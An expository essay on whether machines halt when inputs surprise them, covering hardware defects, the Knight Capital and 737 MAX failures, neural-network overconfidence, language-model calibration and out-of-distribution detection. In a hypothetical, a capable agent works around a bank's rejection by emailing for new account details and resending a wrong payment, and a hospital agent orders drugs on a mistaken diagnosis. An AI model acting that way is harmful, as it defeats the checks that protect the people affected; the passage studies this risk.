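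Repeating a calculation works better, because many defects are intermittent and the same instruction with the same inputs can give a right answer one moment and a wrong one the next. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, used this to find faulty servers. Their tool mainly duplicates instructions in a program and compares the results, much as Schneider's storage processors compared two copies of a write request, except that both copies run on the same processor. They tried it on more than 3,000 Google servers already suspected or known to be defective. The added checks found 39% more defective machines than the same programs' checks of their final output. This method would still miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time.

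Whether a corrupted value stops a program can depend on where the value ends up. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models. In one case, a defect corrupted the bookkeeping for dividing data among parts of a model, so the sizes no longer matched and the program crashed a few lines later. In another, training continued, but the model's measured error occasionally jumped. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same saved state, and the jumps appeared in at least six runs, often at different steps. A person had to notice the jumps and stop the job, which could have saved damaged copies of the model in the meantime. The usual diagnostic tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective devices.

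### Programs that carried on

Some of the most expensive examples involve sound hardware and programs that followed their instructions exactly. Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces how the router lost Knight more than $460 million.

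The router still contained an old routine, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to count the shares traded and stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program without retesting the routine. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. The new software reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg.

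On 1 August, orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server and started the old routine. Without a working count, the routine kept sending orders for shares customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

The machine could execute every step in this sequence. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC notes that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.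 Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the original MCAS used only one per flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded to the false reading as it would have to a true one and moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots repeatedly countered the movement, but MCAS kept starting again.

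Less than five months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the sensor MCAS was using jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. The two crashes killed 346 people. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault on both flights. Boeing's revised version compares them and keeps MCAS inactive if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now stops on this particular fault because engineers wrote a check for it after the accidents.

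Other programs carry on because nobody thought an assumption needed stating. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a long effort to give computers common sense, gave the example of a medical expert system that diagnoses a rusty car with measles. A skin disease program might ask whether the patient has spots and what colour they are, and "yes" and "reddish-brown" are valid answers for a car as well as for a child. MYCIN could reject a bacterium missing from its list, but this program can't reject the car because it never asks whether the patient is human.

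*Interaction with Expert*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a less absurd case. A diagnostic program received the symptoms of a 17-year-old with a persistent fever, headache and heart trouble. It ranked lung cancer first, with a certainty of 0.81, although the patient had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. A physician agreed that the symptoms fitted lung cancer but would never have expected it in someone so young. The program gained rules excluding certain cancers in young patients only after the physician objected.

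### What remains of the premise

Programs stop fairly dependably when an input has the wrong form, such as words in place of a number or an address outside the available memory. Programming languages and operating systems include many checks for such errors, so a program can catch some that its programmer didn't foresee. Programs stop much less dependably when an input has the right form but the wrong meaning, as with Facebook's file size of zero or the faulty sensor reading on the 737 MAX.

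Narrowness helps with the first kind of surprise. A program that accepts only one file format will reject a photograph of an invoice or a supplier's handwritten letter, so it won't misread either. A company has this protection even if nobody planned it, and loses it when it buys a reader that accepts photographs and letters.

Whether the word "tend" in the premise is justified depends on how often the surprises that programs meet in use are malformed. None of these studies measured that. The Postgres researchers chose which defects to insert, the Ballista team chose which inputs to test, and the fleet studies count defective chips. Together they support a weaker premise, that narrow programs often halt on malformed inputs and on some internal errors but commonly continue when a false value looks acceptable.

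### Stopping and limited reach

One could accept all this and still argue that narrow machines are safer because they can't do much. The expert system that diagnoses measles in a car doesn't stop, but it can only display its diagnosis, and a person reading it will probably see that it is absurd. The program's limited range of effects on the world protects people here.

Limiting what a program can do has an advantage over any check, because it works even when the mistake goes undetected. A typing error, a faulty processor or an unforeseen situation can't make a program pay a stranger if it can pay only suppliers on an approved list. The program's mistakes can still be costly, but its owner can work out their limits in advance.

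Limiting a program to a few kinds of action doesn't always limit the harm it can do. Knight's router had essentially one kind of action, sending orders, but it could repeat that action millions of times before anyone stopped it. It left the firm with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. The total was more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account. MCAS could only lower the nose, which was enough to crash an aircraft. The harm also depends on how much each action can do, how often the machine can repeat it and whether anyone can undo it in time.

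Even if a machine never halted on surprises, generalization may remove the protection of having a person see its conclusions before they are acted on. Suppose a hospital replaces its old diagnostic program with a general agent that can read records, order tests and write prescriptions. Both systems might make the same mistake about a patient, but the old program would show it to a doctor, while the agent could order a drug based on it.

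Greater competence can also help a machine get past obstacles that would have stopped a mistake. Suppose a program tries to pay a supplier the wrong amount, and the bank rejects the payment because the supplier's account is closed. A simple payment program has no check for the wrong amount, but it stops because it has no other way to complete the payment. A capable agent with access to email could ask the supplier for new bank details and send the wrong amount again.

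Part of this difference comes from owners' decisions rather than from generalization itself. A general agent can act on a hospital's prescriptions or a company's bank account only if someone gives it access. Owners have a reason to do this, since an agent that can handle many tasks is more useful with many tools, but they can also withhold access or cap the size and number of its payments. Such limits would restore some of the old protection even if the agent does not recognize that a situation is unfamiliar.

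## Why a learned system answers every input

The invoice program without a currency list halted when the first invoice in a batch was in yen, because one of its variables had no value. The program was unintentionally what mathematicians call a partial function, one that has no output for some inputs. A trained neural network is total, meaning that it has an output for every possible input, because it is built as a long chain of multiplications and additions with a simple function between one layer and the next, and every step gives a result for any numbers it receives.

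The software around a network can still halt. Code that expects a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels will usually raise an exception if it receives a text file. But this code checks only the input's form, as similar checks in conventional programs do, and any picture of the right size passes. The network itself therefore does return an output for every input. How much this matters depends on which outputs the designers provided.

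### Softmax and "none of these"

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of several classes. Its last layer gives every class a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's outputs are all positive and sum to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the answer, and engineers commonly treat that probability as the classifier's confidence.

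Suppose the company trains a classifier to sort its post into invoices, receipts and credit notes. With invented scores, three documents might come out like this:

| Document | Scores (invoice, receipt, credit note) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A typical invoice | 5, 2, 1 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |
| A holiday postcard | 1, 0, 0 | 57.6%, 21.2%, 21.2% |
| A restaurant menu | −3, −6, −7 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |

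For the invoice, the three exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the first probability is 148.4 / 158.5, or 93.6%. The classifier also labels the postcard an invoice, but with less confidence, and a program could send anything below 80% to a clerk. It wouldn't send the menu, which also gets 93.6% even though its scores are all negative, which looks like evidence against every class. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and these are the same for the menu as for the real invoice.

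Like the invoice reader, a learned system can return "none of these" only if that is one of its outputs. Even if the company added that output and trained it with postcards and menus as examples, a court summons might still score highest as an invoice.

Large language models use softmax to choose each token, a word or piece of a word, from their whole vocabulary. They can decline to answer without an extra output for doing so, because "I don't know" is an ordinary sequence of tokens. Training determines how probable that sequence is after a given question.

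### Confidence far from the training data

A total function does little harm when confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the postcard, but confidence can also rise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a large class of networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that the space of inputs divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

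The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α:

1. The points αx lie on a straight line outwards from the origin. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants for the class.
3. For almost every x, one class has a larger v_k · x than all the others, so its lead over them grows in proportion to α.
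4. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the probability of that class approaches one.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

Suppose a classifier separates invoices from receipts by the width w of the paper in centimetres. After training, it computes a score of 0.5w for "invoice" and 0.2w + 3.6 for "receipt", so the probability of "invoice" is 1 / (1 + exp(3.6 − 0.3w)). It correctly labels a receipt 8 cm wide with 77% confidence and an invoice 21 cm wide with 94% confidence. A poster 84 cm wide is four times as wide as any invoice in the training data, but the classifier labels it an invoice with 99.99999996% confidence.

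Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on image classifiers by finding how much they had to scale random noise to produce 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, so most of the scaled inputs were not valid images. Even when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into that range, the ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

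A threshold on softmax confidence can't catch these inputs, and dividing all the scores by a constant only makes the required α larger. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the result to other measures of uncertainty and to methods that combine several ReLU networks.

Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence on ordinary noise from 82.5% to 10%, the value for ten equal probabilities, without reducing accuracy. The median multiplier needed for extreme confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so such confidence was harder to reach but still possible. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities far away. Learning therefore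 produces high confidence on remote inputs only in certain architectures.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Later experiments on ordinary networks showed the opposite tendency. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that outputs often move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input, which the paper calls the optimal constant solution. This solution is the share of each class in the training data for an ordinary classifier, and the average of the training answers for a network trained to predict a number using squared error.

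The researchers used eight image and text datasets, with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the others because its unfamiliar set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident on those anyway.

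Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to a limited set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks with each multiplication. The biases are the same for every input, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

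Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and equal biases. If a familiar photograph adds 8 to the score of the correct class and nothing to the others, its confidence is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 9), or 99.7%. If an unfamiliar photograph adds only 0.5, confidence drops to 15.5%, close to the 10% of a blind guess.

There are exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a wrong answer, produced larger signals than normal images and moved the outputs away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the pictures moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding scattered noise raised them. The researchers suspect the network had learned to read uneven texture as wrinkles. The yen invoice may well belong with these cases, because it carries the symbol the reader has learned to associate with yuan.

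Nor would anything drift for the Canadian invoice, because it looks like an American one and produces the same signal.

### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues studied inputs whose size grows without limit, which makes the signal inside the network grow too. Kang and colleagues studied inputs that stay within a normal range of values but have less of the structure that the weights respond to, so the signal shrinks. A poster in the paper-width example is unfamiliar in the first way, and a blurred photograph is unfamiliar in the second.

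Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary images from other datasets fit this account. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on photographs like those it was trained on and 80% on pictures of house numbers. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it stayed far above the 10% expected if the network had returned completely to the constant prediction.

Architecture also matters, and many modern networks include layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks, a common theoretical simplification. In these networks, some training sets make the average output grow without limit unless at least one layer, anywhere in the network, is normalized. Bounded scores can still produce very high confidence,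 since confidence already reaches 99.9% when one of two classes scores 7 higher than the other. Kang and colleagues found the drift towards a constant both with and without normalization, so normalization does not explain it.

When a network predicts a quantity, a runaway output may be easier to handle than a plausible constant, like the 21 degrees that a broken thermometer always reports. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images and meets a brighter scene than any in training. An engineer can cap the voltage or stop the arm when the output leaves its normal range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a plausible mid-range constant causes less suspicion than a value that visibly diverges.

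Many networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, at least on average, so the second half of the premise, that a learned system does not by itself mark such inputs, is too strong. But confidence may fall too little to trigger a stop, and on some unfamiliar inputs it rises.

### Choosing the default action

Returning to a constant output can be useful if that output leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues let a CIFAR-10 system abstain, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

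With ten equally common classes, a fixed guess is right one time in ten. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −4, the guess earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while abstaining always earns 0. As an input becomes less familiar, the predicted rewards drift towards these averages, and the system abstains. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a fixed guess earns an average of 0.1, so the system guesses by default. The default switches between abstaining and guessing when the penalty is one ninth of the reward for a right answer.

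Whether the reader abstains also depends on how common the classes are. Suppose 90% of the company's invoices are in euros. Under the same training rewards, a fixed guess of "euros" would earn an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5, so the reader would tend to pay unreadable invoices in euros. The company would need a penalty above 9 for wrong answers to make abstention the default.

In tests on four image datasets, the reward-predicting systems abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while standard classifiers almost never abstained. A standard classifier learns to reproduce the correct label, and "abstain" is never the correct label in its training data, so the constant output it drifts towards on unfamiliar images gives abstention no weight. The reward-predicting systems did increasingly better than the classifiers as the images changed, but both earned similar rewards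 on familiar images, so a test on those alone would have missed most of the difference.

Language models can acquire a default in a similar way. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, using Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. In one experiment they rewarded a right answer with +2 and penalized a wrong one with −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a guess had some chance of being right. When abstaining scored 0, they increasingly abstained. On a four-choice question, a blind guess scores an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75, which is better than −3 and worse than 0.

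The researchers also fine-tuned models on example answers. When the examples unfamiliar to the model were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. In a control, they gave the same number of examples this label but chose them regardless of familiarity. That model also answered "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A developer who wants a model to decline at the right times therefore has to find out which examples are unfamiliar to the model before fine-tuning it.

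These results weaken the premise considerably. A network must return something for every input, but its designers decide whether it can abstain and how heavily training penalizes a wrong answer, so whether it guesses or declines by default is largely a design choice. That choice takes effect only when the input is unfamiliar enough to weaken the signal, so it offers little protection against the yen sign or the Canadian dollar.

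### Calibration when the inputs change

Many systems act on the confidence figure, for example by passing a case to a person when confidence is low. This works best if the figure is calibrated, meaning the system is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bands of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. An ECE of 0.20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

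Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that as neural networks became more accurate, their calibration got worse. On a set of photographs, the confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number fitted on held-out data. Dividing the invoice scores of 5, 2 and 1 by 2 lowers confidence from 93.6% to 73.6% without changing the answer.

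The held-out data came from the training distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues applied 80 distortions to CIFAR-10 images. The median expected calibration error was 0.127 for an ordinary network and 0.049 with temperature scaling. For the worst quarter of distortions, the errors were at least 0.288 and 0.180, respectively. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks reduced the median to 0.037 and the upper quartile to 0.110.

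Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image model designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on familiar images. On a newly collected set of test photographs, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051. But unfamiliar images raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new designs, and ECE fell in the new ones because the increase partly cancelled their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling improved calibration on familiar images by removing this underconfidence, but under the most severe distortions it left EVA's ECE 0.034 higher than with no correction.

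*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar limit for large models that interpret satellite images. On images with heavy artificial cloud, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The correction was fitted on clear images, so it contained no information about clouds. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, worked better, roughly halving the overconfidence at about the same accuracy.

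### Confidence in large language models

A language model's confidence can mean how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question, or the percentage it states when asked how sure it is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured the first kind by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were well calibrated on standard question sets. If answers that made up 70% of the samples were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its training loss by making them less likely, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. Both apply to most of the models people use.

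Stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. Always guessing and stating 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five did worse than the guessing baseline. Some questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. On these, strong models typically stated 25%, which is suitably cautious, but the scale they had to use defined 25 as a random guess, which may have helped.

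Questions that only seem answerable are harder. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 language groups. The models remained highly confident on unfamiliar topics, yet even the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got only 67.9% of the questions right. The models also differed sharply in how often they committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 gave a non-committal answer to 1.7% of the questions and a wrong one to 43.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave a non-committal answer to 38.8% and a wrong one to 21.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 also gave fewer right answers, 39.5% against 55.1%.

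Newer models still give wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by models from six laboratories. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly every answer and was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Across all six laboratories, 120 of the 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80%.

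Open mathematical problems are an extreme test, because no solution exists in the training data. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then attempted the 87 that proved suitable. It had given itself an average chance of 61.7% on these, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled 9. The selection probably exaggerates the gap, since a list of problems that look solvable to the model will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

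The estimates would still help a mathematician decide which problems to try first. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70, so its success rate was about three times as high in the first group. But a system that went ahead whenever its stated chance reached 75% would have failed on 13 of 17 attempts.

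## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while generalizing to them

A designer who doesn't trust a network's confidence can add a detector, which is a rule that uses each input, or the network's reaction to it, to judge whether the input is unfamiliar and stops the machine if it seems to be. The argument's third premise is that broader generalization doesn't extend the ability to stop. This premise fails if detectors improve as fast as the networks they monitor. Image recognition offers the most direct test, because researchers have measured both generalization and detection on the same networks.

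### New appearances and new kinds

*COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift that make images unfamiliar. In a covariate shift, known classes look different because of lighting, style or image quality. In a semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from the training data. A system should normally answer after a covariate shift and decline after a semantic one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. That model should still recognize pedestrians.

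For the invoice reader, a new page layout is a covariate shift. The yen invoice is a semantic shift, because yen is not one of the reader's four currencies. The Canadian invoice is also a semantic shift, although it looks just like an American one.

Researchers disagree about when a system should answer and when it should decline. *COOkeD* counts every covariate-shifted input as familiar, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some covariate shifts make the question unanswerable. If a coffee stain covers the currency and the amount on a document, it is still the same kind of document, but the system reading it should decline to answer. Whether a detector has made a mistake therefore depends partly on what its owner wanted.

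Semantic shifts also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs are new kinds of input that resemble familiar ones, as a yen invoice resembles a yuan invoice. Far-OOD inputs, such as a restaurant menu, are new kinds that look different from familiar ones.

### How detectors score an input

Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its top answer, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The detector flags inputs with low confidence. This works reasonably well because confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues found, but it misses unfamiliar inputs on which confidence stays high.

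The energy score uses the same class scores z₁, …, z_K without turning them into probabilities:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A high energy counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Unlike softmax, energy reflects the overall level of the scores, which makes a difference for the three documents that the company's post classifier scored earlier:

| Document | Scores | Top probability | Energy |
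|---|---|---|---|
| A typical invoice | 5, 2, 1 | 93.6% | −5.07 |
| A holiday postcard | 1, 0, 0 | 57.6% | −1.55 |
| A restaurant menu | −3, −6, −7 | 93.6% | 2.93 |

A threshold of −3 on energy would stop both the postcard and the menu. But energy fails on unfamiliar inputs that produce high scores. In the classifier that sorted documents by paper width, the 84 cm poster has an energy of −42, compared with −10.6 for a real invoice, so the poster looks more familiar than the invoice.

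Feature-distance methods compare an input's features, the numbers that a network computes in its next-to-last layer, with those of familiar inputs. Familiar inputs of the same class tend to have similar features. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much the familiar examples vary. For example, paper width might be the only feature, with invoices averaging 21 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The method would then catch a poster 84 cm wide, which lies 63 standard deviations from the average, but miss a court summons 21 cm wide, because its distance is zero.

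The detector misses the summons because the network's training never required a feature that distinguishes a summons from an invoice. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this a basic flaw in any detector built on a classifier. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance at detecting the dogs.

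Density models do not use classes. They learn p(x), how likely each input is under the training distribution, and a detector can flag the unlikely ones. Several groups found in 2018 and 2019 that these models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, even though the method seems the most principled. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

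The most likely outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect that it came from a different coin. Sequences with about 60 heads are each less likely, but there are so many of them that one nearly always turns up.

A good density model can also be a worse detector than a bad one. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, each input is a single measurement. Familiar inputs average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the familiar inputs perfectly scores an input as more unusual the farther it is from 0. Given one input of each kind, it picks out the unfamiliar one 85.5% of the time. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs far below 0 scores higher measurements as more unusual, and it succeeds 92.1% of the time. The wrong model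 does better because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie above the familiar ones, and the density of familiar inputs, p(x), contains no information about where unfamiliar inputs lie.

### Error rates and rare events

The usual measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for flagging inputs, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one.

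The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Some papers instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts. Both measures are called FPR95, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

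Neither measure takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector stops 95 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector stops 4,995 of them.

Of the system's 5,090 stops, 95 (1.9%) are justified. For half the stops to be justified, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If one input in ten were unfamiliar, 68% of the original detector's stops would be justified.

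A detector can be useful even if few of its stops are justified. A clerk who spends a minute on each stop would take 85 hours to find 95 bad invoices, which could be worthwhile if each one would have led to a payment twenty times too large. But people who see fifty false alarms for every real one may start approving the stopped invoices without checking them.

### Current detection rates

The most widely used test collection is OpenOOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues evaluated about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), most of them on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their results for three of the basic scores, all on the same ResNet-50 network, appear below. The FPR95 figures come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), which used the same far-OOD sets.

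| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the false-positive rate is 38.4%, only about one stop in 400 would be justified. Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors, so the gap between the two columns is partly due to how the categories were defined.

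Some methods do better, but none is best on every benchmark. ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's features before computing the energy, reached 95.7% on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.5%, while plain softmax confidence reached 90.7%.

Several newer detectors use CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, or later models that handle both images and text. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average far-OOD AUROC of 99.6% and an FPR95 of 4.3% for a detector built on a multimodal language model. Near-OOD images remain much harder. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on a far-OOD set of textures, but 84.2% on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, where its FPR95 was 60.9%. The best current methods therefore detect an unfamiliar input well when it looks obviously different, but poorly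 when it resembles something familiar, as the yen invoice does.

### When detection is unlearnable

Some of this difficulty is mathematical. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as its training examples increase. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

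Detection is provably not learnable if it must work for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the same input could be either. For example, a detector trained on American invoices might receive a dollar invoice that could be American or Canadian. The best rule is to accept it if Canadian invoices are rare and reject it if they are common. The American examples don't show how common Canadian invoices will be, so no rule learned from them can be best in both cases.

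Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping combinations if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, the detector's class of functions includes at least one that flags it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many points its functions can label in every possible way.
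- There is no limit to how many inputs one of its functions can accept as familiar.

Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that a classifier can learn from enough examples. This doesn't help them detect unfamiliar inputs, because there are gaps between the familiar examples, and an unfamiliar input could lie in any of them.

Detection is learnable in principle if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. But with one familiar class, this requires a function class that includes almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this result has little practical use.

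Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more useful conditions when they allowed the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. Non-overlap alone was still not enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang, Li and colleagues. But detection became learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. As examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all the familiar inputs that occur.

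These results are consistent with the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection. They rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that works for a particular factory or road where engineers know roughly what could appear and how different it would look.

### Training for detection can harm generalization

Detectors often flag images of known classes as unfamiliar when only their appearance has changed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues repeated their tests after adding blurred, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the set that detectors should accept. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, and for softmax confidence it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same weakness in CLIP-based detectors. A system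 that stops on every flagged input would therefore stop on many images that its classifier could have classified correctly.

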